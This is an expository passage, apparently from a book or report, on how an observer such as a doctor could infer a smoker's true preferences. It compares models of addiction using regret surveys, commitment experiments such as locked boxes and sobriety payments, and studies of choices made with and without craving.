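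Mistakes about the amount of noise are usually milder. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a wrong noise level only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant. If Dana counts the harm in full and her noise parameter is really 2, smoking is worth 4.4 to her instead of 2.2, still a gain. But gains are only sure to remain gains, and losses to remain losses, if the observer infers all the rewards on one scale. With a β of 0.6 and the harm fixed at 10, the same change in noise raises v from 8.2 to 10.4 and turns a loss of 1.8 into a gain of 0.4.

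*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes theoretical results showing that wrong models almost always lead to wrong rewards, and that where actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model can cause an almost unlimited error in the rewards. These results show what can happen, and typical errors may do much less damage. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points to another common error, assuming that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. If Dana learned from her first attempt to quit, her record may mix choices she made when she expected quitting to be easy with later ones she made knowing it was not.

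Behavior alone cannot supply the model, so an observer has to assume one or learn it from other data. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell showed that decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about preferences than decisions made with certainty. For example, officials may have to decide whether to quarantine travelers. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, every official releases the traveler, and no number of such cases would show how officials weigh freedom against public health. They have to weigh the two when a traveler has symptoms but no test result. With enough cases at different levels of risk, an observer can find the level at which an official switches from release to quarantine, which reveals the official's priorities. This method can work even for officials who ignore some of the evidence, as long as the observer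 has a suitable list of what they might be ignoring.

Dana faces the same stakes every evening, so an observer would learn more from a few choices with different stakes than from another year of evenings. Her doctor could ask what she did after a health scare, or what she chooses in the morning for the evening ahead. With only a count of how often she smokes, the doctor should conclude that smoking is worth 2.2 to Dana if she weighs the delayed harm in full when she lights up. A colleague who doubts that assumption will then know what to dispute.

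## What regret and intentions to quit show

Dana's doctor can learn more by asking her about her evenings than by only counting them. Researchers have asked thousands of smokers whether they regret starting, whether they want to stop and when they plan to. Most regret starting and want to stop. Regret alone does not rule out Becker and Murphy's careful planner, because a rational smoker who had bad luck would also regret starting. The observer therefore has to look at exactly what a smoker regrets.

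### How many smokers regret starting

*The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004) reports on a survey of over 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Interviewers called random numbers in late 2002 and asked smokers how strongly they agreed that, given a second chance, they "would not have started smoking". About 90% agreed or strongly agreed, with nearly the same share in each country. Regret was more common among older smokers, women, people who had tried to quit more often and people who felt more addicted.

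Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, found a lower figure in a 2014 American web panel. They asked 1,331 smokers, "If you had it to do over again, would you start smoking cigarettes?" and let them answer yes, no or don't know. Of them, 71.5% answered no, 21% don't know and about 8% yes.

Nayak and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the different answer options, since the 2002 survey used a five-point scale, or from the switch from telephone to web. The scale alone can't explain it, because when researchers put a similar statement to 1,284 smokers from the same panel in 2015, using a five-point scale, still only a little over 70% regretted starting. The switch to the web can't explain all of it either, because an American web survey in 2010 found regret among about 85%.

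Smokers who aren't sure may account for much of the difference. If we leave out the "don't know" answers from 2014, about 90% of the remaining smokers regretted starting, the same as in 2002. Someone with no firm view may well agree with a statement an interviewer reads out, but tick "don't know" on a screen. In either case, few smokers are content to have started.

The 2015 survey also combined regret, felt addiction and plans to quit into an index of discontent, which researchers have used in disputes over the costs and benefits of US tobacco rules. On this index, 59.8% of smokers fell in the "very high" category and 3.6% in "very low". The "very high" category is broader than its name suggests, since it includes smokers who regret starting, feel addicted and intend to quit someday, but not within the next year. Only about 35% of the sample planned to quit within a year.

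Estimates of how many smokers want to quit depend even more on the question. Mullins and Borland, in *Do smokers want to quit?*, asked 601 smokers in the Australian state of Victoria in 1993 whether they would quit if they could do so painlessly. Three-quarters said they would, and 12% had no interest in stopping. But only about 40% of smokers intended to stop within three months. More recently, *Smoking Abstinence Self-Efficacy, Decisional Balance, and Quitting Desire Among Adult Smokers* found an "earnest desire to quit" among 79.5% of male and 73.6% of female smokers in Saudi Arabia.

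American smokers show the same gap between wanting to quit and quitting. About two-thirds want to quit, but the success rate in 2024 was 11.4%. Nayak and colleagues cite an older estimate that 6% of those who try succeed.

"I want to quit" can mean that a smoker would prefer to be a nonsmoker, or that she thinks this is worth the difficulty of quitting. The question about painless quitting measures only the first. The invented smoker from earlier gets 60 units a year if she continues, or 40 in the first year and 65 in each later year if she quits. With a discount factor of 0.75, continuing is slightly better for her. If quitting were painless, she would get 65 from the first year on, which is worth 260, and she would quit at once. She could therefore be one of the three-quarters in Victoria and still be a rational addict.

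### How a rational smoker comes to regret starting

According to the four-country survey paper, such widespread regret casts doubt on the view that people maximize their welfare when they take up smoking and continue. An earlier economic model challenges that inference. Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, assume that an addictive good harms some people more than others, that each person has a belief about how much it would harm her, and that she updates this belief correctly as she uses the good. Her choices are the best she can make given what she believes, and she sticks to her plans. Yet if she becomes addicted, she regrets both her past use and her initial belief about the harm.

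Suppose some people are prone to addiction and others are not, and nobody can tell in advance which they are. Someone who never smokes gets 70 units a year. A beginner gets 74 in her first year, whichever type she is. After that, a person who isn't prone goes on getting 74 and can stop whenever she likes. A prone person is hooked by the end of the first year, and from then on she is in the position of the 60/40/65 smoker. With a discount factor of 0.75, the totals are:

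| | Not prone | Prone |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 280 | 280 |
| Start | 296 | 254 |
| After one year, continue | 296 | 240 |
| After one year, quit | 280 | 235 |

She gains 16 from starting to smoke if she isn't prone and loses 26 if she is, so starting is worth the risk as long as she thinks her chance of being prone is below 38%. If she thinks it is 10%, starting is worth about 292 to her, compared with 280 for never starting, so she starts.

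During the first year she notices that she craves a cigarette as soon as she wakes up. Suppose 80% of prone beginners have such cravings and 10% of the others do. By Bayes' rule, her chance of being prone is now

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

If she had known this before her first cigarette, starting would have been worth only about 276 to her, and she would not have started. So she can truthfully tell an interviewer that she would not start again. But she should still keep smoking, because continuing is worth more than quitting whichever type she is. After a second year of morning cravings, the chance that she is the prone type would rise to 88% and she would regret starting more, but she should still keep smoking.

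If she also feels very addicted and never plans to quit, the 2015 index would correctly classify her as discontented, in its second-highest category, even though she isn't making a mistake.

The model can fit the surveys' regret rates of 70% to 90% because the surveys covered only people who still smoked. If beginners judged their own chances correctly, those who started would all have less than a 38% chance of being prone, so fewer than 38% of them would turn out to be prone and regret starting. But that share can be much higher among those who still smoke years later. Suppose 100 people start and 20 are prone. Twenty years later, all 20 still smoke, while 75 of the other 80 have stopped as their lives changed. Then 20 of the 25 remaining smokers, or 80%, regret starting.

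Beginners may also be too optimistic about themselves. Orphanides and Zervos expect that, among people prone to addiction, mainly those who believe it could not happen to them will become addicted. Scientific American's *Dangerous Optimism* reports a study in which 60% of smokers aged 12 to 17 agreed that they could smoke for a few years and then quit if they wanted to, compared with 26% of nonsmokers the same age. The Orphanides and Zervos model would predict this difference, but the smokers may also have talked themselves into the belief after they started smoking.

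On the other side, *The New Cigarette Paternalism* (2002), an article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, argues that people exaggerate the dangers of smoking. It puts the real loss at six to eight years of life, whereas men guessed 10.1 years and women 14.8. It also says that people aged 16 to 19 think the risk of lung cancer is much higher than adults do. But a teenager who overestimates smokers' risk of lung cancer can still start smoking because she underestimates her own risk of getting hooked.

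Many smokers seem not to have had a belief to update, which is harder for the model to explain. When they started, more than half of Nayak and colleagues' sample hadn't thought about how long they would smoke. Those who started without much thought were also more likely to regret it. Orphanides and Zervos could answer that people often act as if they had weighed a risk they never put into words, but then it would be hard to find out from a survey what they believed.

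Regret about starting is therefore weak evidence about which model fits Dana. Present-biased smokers, smokers whose cues override their preferences, and rational smokers who learned too late would all regret starting.

### Questions that would separate the models

A doctor can learn more by asking Dana about her recent cigarettes and her next ones. If an answer seems to conflict with rational addiction, a defender of the theory can explain it in three ways: the smoker learned something, quitting is hard, or she is still trying out ways to quit. How well each explanation works depends on the answer.

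| The smoker's answer | Learning | Cost of quitting | Trying out methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would not start again | Explains it | Explains why she continues | Not needed |
| Tonight's cigarette was a mistake | Only if she learned something after lighting it | Only if she ignores what going without would have cost | Only if it was a test that went wrong |
| I will make the same mistake tomorrow | No | No | No |
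| I should have quit last year, though I have learned nothing since | No | Yes, unless she counts the withdrawal | No |
| My next attempt will work, as I believed about the last five | No | No | For a while, if each method is new |

A rational addict can dislike being a smoker, but she thinks each cigarette is her best option given the craving she already has. If Dana tells her doctor that she shouldn't have smoked last night, present bias or a cue that put her in the hot mode can easily explain her regret. Under the temptation model, her mistake was keeping a pack in the house, because once it was there, resisting would have been even worse for her than smoking.

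Whether someone reports regret can depend on when they are asked. The morning after enjoying an expensive dinner on credit, a person has only the bill left and may grumble about it even if the dinner was a good choice. Dana is in a similar position, since by breakfast the pleasure of her cigarette is over and the harm is still to come. Her doctor should ask whether the cigarette was worth it, counting the pleasure, and whether she knew anything this morning that she didn't know last night.

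Suppose Dana says, "I'll smoke tomorrow evening, and I'll be wrong to." Learning can't explain this, because someone who expects tomorrow's experience to show that smoking is a mistake already has reason to believe it today. If quitting were unpleasant enough to outweigh the benefits, she would predict that she'll smoke, but she would consider it the right choice. She also wouldn't call it a mistake if she planned to smoke as part of a test.

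This is the most telling of the five answers, but many smokers with present bias would never give it. A naive smoker predicts that she will abstain tomorrow, and the smokers Chaloupka and colleagues followed were far too hopeful about abstaining. Dana's doctor has good evidence against rational addiction if she predicts her own mistakes, but learns very little if she doesn't.

Older smokers are a good group to study for regret that doesn't come from learning something new. *Are mature smokers misinformed?* compared what smokers aged 50 to 70 believed about their future health with estimates of each person's actual risks, and found that on the whole they were not overly optimistic. A 62-year-old smoker who has known for years about both the risks and her own addiction can't blame last year's smoking on ignorance.

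The 60/40/65 smoker could still regret not quitting without having made a mistake. She wishes she had quit two years ago because the withdrawal would now be behind her, much as people wish they had learned a language at school even though they didn't want to sit through the lessons. Her regret is evidence against rational addiction only if she thinks quitting would have been worthwhile even counting the bad first year, and she thought so, or could have, at the time.

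Becker and Murphy expected rational smokers to fail at quitting while looking for a method that suits them. Bose and Makris (2010), in *Compulsive and Addictive Consumption*, add that a smoker may not know how her own cravings work. Their example is an academic who smokes under deadline pressure to help her concentrate. Smoking may really help, or she may need a cigarette to concentrate only because she has smoked so much in the past. She can find out only by changing how much she smokes and seeing what happens to her cravings. Some failed attempts to quit are therefore experiments that a perfectly rational smoker would make.

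In Bose and Makris's model, forcing this smoker to change her behavior would not make her better off, but telling her how cravings work could. They mention that one of them quit with a method based on the idea that the benefits of smoking are mostly an illusion that smoking creates.

But a rational experimenter learns from her results. Suppose Dana first thought it equally likely that her success rate was 40% or 5%. She would have given her first attempt a 22.5% chance of success. After two failures she should give the next one 15%, and after five failures about 8%. A new method can justify some fresh hope, but repeated failures are also evidence about her, whatever the method. If she says before the sixth attempt that she is as confident as she was before the first, naive present bias explains this well, while learning and experimenting do not. Each time, she expects that tomorrow she will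 care more about the harm than she actually will.

Poor memory is another possible explanation. *Indexing Quit-Smoking Interest among Norwegian Smokers 2019-2021* cites findings that smokers in England failed to report a substantial proportion of their unsuccessful attempts. Someone who forgets her failures can't learn from them, and will stay hopeful even without present bias. Surveys probably undercount failed attempts as a result.

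Dana's two attempts are too few to tell these explanations apart. A fall in confidence from 22.5% to 15% is hard to detect in what someone says. Her doctor would learn more by writing down her forecast before the next attempt, then comparing it with what she does and with her forecast for the following attempt.

### Do smokers mean what they say?

This evidence is useless if smokers just say what people want to hear. *Talk is cheap*, a blog post from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, argues that they do. It gives the example of people who oppose a new supermarket and tell surveys that they prefer small local shops, then shop at the supermarket once it opens. Likewise, it argues, a smoker who says she wants to quit becomes "at least a repentant sinner". On this view, Dana's 90 evenings reveal what she prefers, even if she says otherwise to be polite.

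As evidence, the post compares what households report buying with what shops sell. The totals roughly match for most goods, but Britain's national spending survey captures less than half of cigarette purchases, and the equivalent American survey captures less than 40%. This is good evidence that people hide how much they smoke, but much weaker evidence that they falsely claim to want to quit, since someone who is ashamed of smoking might well want to stop.

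Comparing survey methods tests more directly whether smokers exaggerate their wish to quit to please an interviewer. If they do, they should exaggerate more on the telephone than in a web survey, which has no interviewer. *Is web interviewing a good alternative to telephone interviewing?* compares 1,668 Dutch smokers who answered online with 404 who answered by telephone.

| Intention to quit | Web | Telephone |
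|---|---|---|
| Within the next month | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Within the next 6 months | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Sometime, beyond 6 months | 56.6% | 44.7% |
| Never | 14.3% | 26.7% |
| Don't know | 4.2% | 0.6% |

Smokers interviewed by telephone were nearly twice as likely as those surveyed online to say they would never quit, the opposite of what we would expect if the IEA's argument were right. The share planning to quit within six months barely differed, at about 25% online and 28% by telephone. Most of the difference was in how many chose "sometime" or "never", so the vague intention to quit one day seems to be the least stable of these answers.

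Yet the same smokers' attitudes differed in the direction the IEA would predict. About 30% of those surveyed by telephone had a negative or very negative view of smoking, compared with 20% of those surveyed online. Perhaps smokers find it easier to agree with an interviewer that smoking is bad than to promise to do something about it. The two groups were also different people, and smokers who join web panels may differ from those who answer the telephone in ways unrelated to embarrassment.

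The comparison also cannot detect smokers who give the respectable answer even when they are alone with a screen. The Norwegian study raises this concern about its own data, because its questions came from the national health directorate and smokers may have felt they knew the right answer. But it also suggests that people who keep smoking may persuade themselves they never much wanted to stop, to make their wishes fit their behavior. Nayak and colleagues cite examples of such reasoning, such as the argument that nonsmokers die of lung cancer too. An observer who corrects only for respectable answers could therefore estimate smokers' wishes less accurately than one who makes no correction.

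Dana's wish to stop smoking can be evidence about her values even though expressing it takes little effort. It would be uninformative only if smokers who value their cigarettes were just as likely to express it as smokers who don't. The Dutch results give no reason to think they are, and they suggest that a plan with a date should count for more than a general wish. Dana has gone beyond wishing and planning by trying to quit twice, and she went through some unpleasant days as a result. Even so, a rational addict looking for a tolerable way to quit would have made those attempts too.

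### When regret bears on well-being

Even if smokers mean what they say, anyone who wants to restrict smoking for smokers' own good still has to show that people are better off with fewer options, and justify the losses of those who would have been happy to smoke. Regret can help with both.

Regret helps with the first because it is the smoker's own judgment that her life would have gone better without cigarettes, so nobody has to impose an outside standard on her. It helps with the second only if it is very common. If half of all smokers were glad they had started, a restriction might hurt as many people as it helped. About 8% would start again, so a restriction would seem to hurt few current smokers, although the 21% who don't know could make that group considerably larger.

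The case is still weaker than a 90% regret rate makes it look. In the example with prone and other beginners, keeping someone from starting leaves her 26 better off if she is prone and 16 worse off if she isn't. A rule that stopped everyone from starting would then do more good than harm only if more than 38% of would-be beginners were prone. A survey of current smokers can't establish that, because it leaves out people who smoked for a few years, enjoyed it and stopped without trouble.

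A smoker's regret that she ever started is a reason to protect sixteen-year-olds from starting, but not a reason to make her own next cigarette harder to get. A tax that pushed the hooked smoker in the example into quitting would leave her 5 worse off by her own reckoning, however much she regretted her first year.

The argument from regret is much weaker for overeating and binge drinking. A man who regrets his last four drinks on Saturday night doesn't usually wish he had never tasted beer, and a rule that took away all his drinks would go well beyond what he regrets. Smoking is unusual because most smokers wish they had never started. But Dana can't undo having started, and if her doctor wants to know whether to help her get through tonight without a cigarette, what she says she wants tonight matters more than whether she regrets starting.

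## What commitment choices and choices under craving show

Dana's doctor could offer her a choice about tonight rather than ask her what she wants. For example, the doctor could offer her a box in the morning to take home that locks her cigarettes away until the next day. The doctor could also have her make the same choice once with a craving and once without, keeping the price and what she knows the same. The models that fit her 90 evenings equally well predict different results in each test.

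### What each model predicts about a locked box

A commitment choice removes or penalizes one's own later options. A smoker makes one when she throws out her last pack or promises to pay a friend $100 if she smokes before Easter. Whether Dana wants to commit depends on what she expects to do in the evening.

If she is a rational addict, she expects to smoke on 90 evenings in 100 and to gain 2.2 each time, so the box would leave her worse off by about 2.0 an evening. Suppose instead that her β is 0.6. If she is sophisticated, she also expects to smoke on 90 evenings, but in the morning each cigarette is worth −1.1 to her, so the box is worth 1.0. If she is naive, she expects to count the harm in full when evening comes and to smoke on only about 14 evenings in 100, so the box is worth only 0.2 to her.

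A fine can have different effects from a lock. The table shows what each would be worth to Dana in the morning, if she had to pay the fine on the spot whenever she smoked. The figures treat the randomness in her choices as slips. The habit row assumes that she has smoked on 20 evenings for every one she didn't, and that she knows how strong her habit is.

| Model | Locked box for one evening | Fine of 5 for smoking |
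|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Present bias, β = 0.6, naive | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Present bias, β = 0.6, sophisticated | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Temptation, u = −1.8 | +2.0 | −2.1 |
| Cues, hot mode on 85% of evenings | +0.6 | −4.2 |
| Habit, v = 9.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

If Dana's problem is temptation, she wants the box but not the fine, because the fine leaves the pack on the table and she would have to resist it. If instead cues put her in the hot mode on 85 evenings in 100, she would smoke on those evenings despite the fine and pay each time. In looser versions of these two models, a higher price weakens the pull to smoke, so a fine would appeal to her more. But a smoker may turn down a fine because she knows it wouldn't stop her.

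### The clinic that supplies the drug

The one good reason for a consistent planner to give up an option is that losing it may reduce her craving. A drug-free clinic might reduce her craving by taking her away from her usual cues. Bernheim and Rangel suggest a way to test that explanation. If she likes the clinic only because it reduces her cravings, she should like it even more if it also supplied the drug on request. She would seldom need it, and if a craving came anyway she could satisfy it. Bernheim and Rangel think real addicts prefer a clinic that doesn't supply the drug, and that many check in because they expect cravings and want to control how they respond.

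A defender of the consistent planner could reply that a supply of the drug down the corridor would sustain the craving. Medication is a cleaner test. Methadone gives heroin users a mild, long-lasting high of its own, so a planner might take it as a substitute. Disulfiram has no such appeal, because it interferes with how the liver breaks down alcohol and makes a drinker feel very ill if he drinks. A planner who wanted to drink less could just drink less, and keep the option of a glass of wine at his daughter's wedding. He has no reason to take disulfiram unless knowing that he can't drink also quiets his craving.

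Bernheim and Rangel conclude that sophisticated present bias is the only theory before theirs that explains such choices well. They doubt the temptation account because it requires the craving to disappear once the drug is out of reach. If Dana would still crave a cigarette in a house without any, the box is worth less to her than the 2.0 in the table.

### Drivers who paid to stay sober

In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) tested whether heavy drinkers would pay for a commitment. He recruited 229 male cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, and asked them to visit his office every evening for three weeks. About a third could choose between two payment schemes. One paid 60 rupees to a man who had been drinking and 120 to a man whose breathalyzer reading was zero. The other paid a flat sum regardless of the reading.

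When the flat sum was 120 rupees, a man who chose the sobriety option could at best break even, yet about half the men chose it. When the flat sum was 150, he would lose 30 rupees a visit, about a tenth of a day's earnings, even if he was always sober. About a third still chose it. A consistent planner would never choose it, because he could take the 150 rupees and stay sober if he wanted to.

Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. The men had received the sobriety payments for three days before they first chose, staff checked that they understood the choice, and the share choosing the sobriety payments rose slightly over the three rounds. Some may have wanted to please the researchers, which Schilbach admits he can't rule out. He also implemented the 90-rupee version of the choice nine times out of ten, so few men actually lost money by choosing the sobriety payments over 150 rupees,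 though he had not told them the odds.

The sobriety option works like a fine, since a man who drank lost 60 rupees but could still easily buy alcohol. The result therefore supports sophisticated present bias more than the strict versions of the temptation and cue models.

It's less clear what the men were committing to. The sobriety payments raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, but total drinking fell by only about 0.3 drinks a day, which could be chance. Most of those who responded just drank later in the evening. The payments also raised the men's savings at the study office by over 50%, so some may have wanted to stay sober to hold on to their wages. Their choice to commit therefore doesn't show that they wanted to give up alcohol. Similarly, if Dana locks up her cigarettes until nine o'clock, she may want to stop smoking, or she may only want to get through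 dinner with her children without a cigarette.

Smokers seem less willing to commit than Schilbach's drivers. In the earlier studies he lists, 11% of smokers in the Philippines and 14% of smokers working for CVS, an American pharmacy chain, accepted contracts that would cost them money only if they failed to quit. He suggests that his drivers, who had been drinking for over a decade on average, had learned not to overestimate their self-control.

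### How well smokers foresee their own choices

Asking what a reward for abstaining is worth to a person can reveal more than a yes-or-no offer, which shows only whether she wants a commitment at that price. Suppose a smoker is offered $50 for a week without cigarettes and thinks that, with the reward, she has a 60% chance of abstaining, so she expects to collect $30. If her preferences are consistent, the offer is worth at most $30 to her, because part of the money only makes up for the trouble of abstaining. If she would give up $35 for it, she must want the incentive to abstain as well as the money.

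In a 12-week experiment, Chaloupka and colleagues used such valuations to estimate how much self-control smokers expected to have. They offered the rewards in randomly chosen weeks and checked a random sample of the smokers' reports with saliva tests.

The smokers' average β was 0.67, and their average believed β was 0.85. Smokers with stronger present bias knew that they had less self-control, but 92% of all the smokers still overestimated how much they had. A smoker with a β of 0.5 typically behaved as if she believed it was about 0.67. Most of these smokers would therefore want some commitment, but less than they needed. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals*, a study of nicotine dependence, also links poor insight into one's own decisions to failing to allow for changes of mind. But its participants chose between sums of money and were free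 to smoke beforehand, so its findings may not apply to smokers during a craving.

Smokers also misjudged what would help them. In the second month, Chaloupka and colleagues gave some of them extra rewards to help them break their addiction. These smokers abstained more in the third month, after the extra rewards had ended. Yet their valuations beforehand implied that they expected almost no lasting benefit, and their valuations afterwards implied that the month had, if anything, made abstaining slightly harder. Chaloupka and colleagues had expected projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will be like one's present ones. Projection bias can explain why an addicted smoker doubts beforehand that a month without cigarettes will change her, but it can't explain why she still doubts this after the month has changed her.

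### People who commit in both directions

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found reasons to be careful even when people accept a commitment offer. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional payment was chosen by 64% when the target was at least 8 visits, 49% when it was 12, and 32% when it was 16. Researchers would usually take these choices as good evidence that people know they lack self-control.

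But Carrera and colleagues also offered the opposite deal, a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the person went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose the conditional payment. Nearly half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less, at the same threshold. Someone may want an incentive to go more or an incentive to go less, but has no reason to want both at once.

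One explanation is noise in people's choices. If only 5% of people want a contract and everyone chooses the wrong option 10% of the time, 14% will accept it, most of them by mistake. Another is that some people like to say yes, or assume a researcher wouldn't offer them something useless. Carrera and colleagues found no sign that people had confused the two contracts. People who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet a target for more visits and less likely to meet one for fewer.

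They also measured how much people would pay for a push to go more often, using small rewards for each visit. At $1 a visit, people expected to go about 13 times but valued the offer at $18.30, about $5 more than they expected to earn. When the researchers told some members how much people overestimate their visits, those members would pay more for a push, but their acceptance of contracts to go more fell by 8 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the contracts left those who accepted them $8 to $19 worse off on average, partly because many missed the target and lost the $80.

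Noise is a less convincing explanation of Schilbach's result. The drivers would have had to choose the wrong option about a third of the time to produce it, but fewer than 7% of them gave inconsistent answers in any week. Social pressure could still have contributed, and Schilbach did not check for it by offering the men a reward for arriving drunk. Dana's doctor could run such a check by letting her choose between $80 outright and $80 only if she smokes on at least five evenings this week. If she chooses the conditional payment and also accepts the locked box, her acceptance of the box is weak evidence of what she wants.

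### Why refusing commitment is weak evidence

Suppose Dana turns down the box. A rational addict would do the same, but so would many smokers who are making a mistake. A naive smoker thinks she doesn't need it, and a smoker like those in the 12-week experiment may think it won't work.

Even a smoker who understands herself perfectly may refuse to lock her cigarettes away, because she can't foresee every evening. Suppose she loses 2 from a cigarette on four evenings out of five, but gains 10 from one on the fifth, after a terrible day. A box she can't open would prevent losses of 8 over the five evenings but also the gain of 10, so she should refuse it, even though on most evenings she would like someone to stop her.

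A fine is more flexible, but she has to pay it whenever it fails to stop her. If a fine of 3 stops her on all four ordinary evenings, she saves 8, pays 3 on the bad one, and comes out 5 ahead. If her present bias is so strong that the fine stops her on only one of the four, she saves 2 and pays 12. The worse she knows her self-control is, the less she may want a fine. This would explain why the gym members who learned about their overconfidence committed less.

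Small costs can also deter people from committing. Schilbach cites an experiment in which 59% of students chose to restrict their later options when doing so was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents. Their wish for self-control may have been real but worth less than 25 cents to them, or many may have accepted the free offer without much thought.

If Dana accepts the box at a definite cost, refuses the opposite offer, and accepts the box again after using it for a week, the doctor has good evidence against the consistent planner model. Refusing the box would barely favor rational addiction over naive present bias.

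### The same choice with and without a craving

In the simplest versions of rational addiction and present bias, a cue should have no effect on what Dana chooses. Walking past a group of smokers doesn't change the price of a cigarette, her past smoking or her knowledge of the harm. If she smokes more after walking past them, these versions leave out something that affects her choice.

But they are easy to repair. Laibson (2001), in *A Cue-Theory of Consumption*, keeps the rational planner and assumes that consuming a product is more rewarding in the presence of a cue that has often accompanied it. A man who always has popcorn at the cinema may enjoy it more there than at home. Laibson's consumer has sudden bursts of impatience and will pay to avoid cues, so she may also commit. In this model the cue gives Dana a better reason to smoke, whereas in Bernheim and Rangel's it makes her smoke whatever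 her reasons. Both models predict that she smokes more when a cue is present, so observing that she does can't distinguish between them.

A choice about a later date is more useful. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues with 13 heroin addicts who had stopped using heroin and were taking buprenorphine, a substitute. They made real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine, which they would receive five days later. Their next regular dose would be overdue by then, so they would be craving regardless of how they felt when they chose. The median value they placed on the extra dose was $35 when they chose just after a regular dose and $60 when they chose just before one, while craving.

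Laibson's planner would give the same answer both times, because she knows what state she will be in when the dose arrives. The dose and the cash were both five days away, so the gap can't be explained by present bias or by a hot mode that only makes people take a drug in front of them. Projection bias is the most likely explanation, although with 13 people the size of the gap is uncertain.

A choice made while calm can rest on a wrong forecast. When these people were craving and could have an extra dose at once, they valued it at $75. The $60 they gave while craving was a better forecast of that value than the $35 they gave while calm. This doesn't prove that the higher figure is the right one for judging their welfare, because what people will pay when the time comes is not the same as the good the dose will do them.

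Smokers make a similar mistake when they predict their cravings. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, an experiment with 98 smokers, some went without cigarettes for 12 hours and then held a lit one without smoking it. Others smoked right up to the start and held a roll of tape. Both groups estimated how much money they would want in return for waiting another five minutes to smoke at a second session, when all of them would be craving. *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings* (Yong, 2008) reports that those who hadn't been craving at the first session raised their price at the second, while those who had been craving lowered theirs slightly. None of these smokers wanted to quit, so people like Dana, who have tried to quit and failed, might predict their cravings better.

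This complicates the locked-box test. At breakfast, when Dana decides whether to take the box, she probably underestimates how much she will want a cigarette that evening. She might accept a box she would have refused if she had remembered the craving, or refuse one because she can't imagine needing it. Schilbach's drivers were less likely to choose sobriety payments when they had been drinking, though he notes that the payments may just have worked better for the men who arrived sober.

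### Does a cue add to the benefit or bypass the comparison?

Bids for goods can show whether people who are craving still compare what they are getting. Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, had 29 methadone patients bid up to $15 for snacks and household items, with a real chance of getting them. Each patient had rated how strongly the items made them think of using drugs. The patients bid in two sessions, one shortly after a methadone dose and the other about 24 hours after a dose.

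Stronger craving raised the patients' bids for items they associated with drugs, but not for equally desirable items they didn't. The effect was larger when the offer included more units, and bad moods did not account for it. The patients were still taking quantity into account, which suggests that craving changes how much a thing seems to be worth rather than stopping people from comparing options. But they had time to think about each bid and no drug was on offer, so a cue could still lead someone to smoke without comparing options when a cigarette is within reach.

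*Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* reviews experiments in which smokers chose between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones after going without cigarettes, usually for 12 to 24 hours. Some studies found that abstaining made smokers more impatient, and others found no effect. An observer therefore shouldn't assume that a craving lowers Dana's β for every kind of choice.

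None of this evidence shows whether the extra value is real. A patient who bids more for a lighter during a craving might enjoy having it more, or might want it more without enjoying it more. Comparing choices at different cue strengths, as Pennesi proposes, would not distinguish these possibilities either.

Redirecting attention is another way to test whether people consider everything they know. Bernheim and Rangel cite experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel in which children could have a small treat at once or a better one if they waited for the experimenter to return. Children waited longer when the small treat was covered or when they were given a toy, even one that other children had shown no interest in. Telling them not to think about the treat backfired, because they kept checking whether they were thinking about it. Children over five preferred to wait with the treat covered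 and could partly explain why that helped, while those under four had no preference.

Covering a treat doesn't change its taste, so Bernheim and Rangel take the effect on choice as evidence that attention affects choice separately from preferences. But covering it also removes a cue, and in Laibson's theory people want a thing less when its cue is gone. A better test leaves the cue in place and reminds the person of something she already knows. Suppose that on a randomly chosen half of her evenings, Dana's phone shows her a message about the harm of smoking as she sits down in her usual chair. If she already takes everything she knows into account, the message should not change how often she smokes. If cues put her in the hot mode on 85 evenings in 100 and the message prevents half of those episodes, she would smoke on only about 62 of every 100 evenings with a message.

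The message might also make her feel guilty and enjoy the cigarette less, which would reduce her smoking even if she had been weighing everything properly. Her doctor could check by asking how much she enjoyed the cigarettes she smoked after a message. If she enjoyed them as much as usual but smoked fewer, attention is the better explanation.

The table shows what the simplest form of each model predicts. The planner who responds to cues is Laibson's. A "later dose" is one that will arrive when the person is in a known state.

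| Model | Pays for a locked box? | Likes a clinic more if it supplies the drug? | Uses more when a cue is present? | Values a later dose more while craving? | Uses less after a reminder of known harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Only if it reduces craving | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rational planner who responds to cues | Only if it removes a cue | Yes, unless the supply is itself a cue | Yes | No | No |
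| Present bias, naive | Almost nothing | Yes, or indifferent | No | No | No |
| Present bias, sophisticated | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Temptation | Yes | No | Yes, if the cue makes the drug more tempting | No | No |
| Cue-triggered use | Yes, if calm when choosing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Habit | Yes, if she knows her habit and prefers to abstain | No | Yes, in the familiar setting | No | Only if it interrupts the routine |
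| Projection bias | No, if calm when choosing | Yes | Yes, if the cue causes craving | Yes | No |

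## Willing and unwilling addicts

Even if the tests with boxes, cues and reminders all succeed, and Dana's doctor learns exactly how her craving leads to a cigarette, the doctor still won't know whether Dana minds. Two smokers can have the same craving for the same reasons and smoke on the same 90 evenings, while one wishes the craving didn't lead to smoking and the other is glad that it does.

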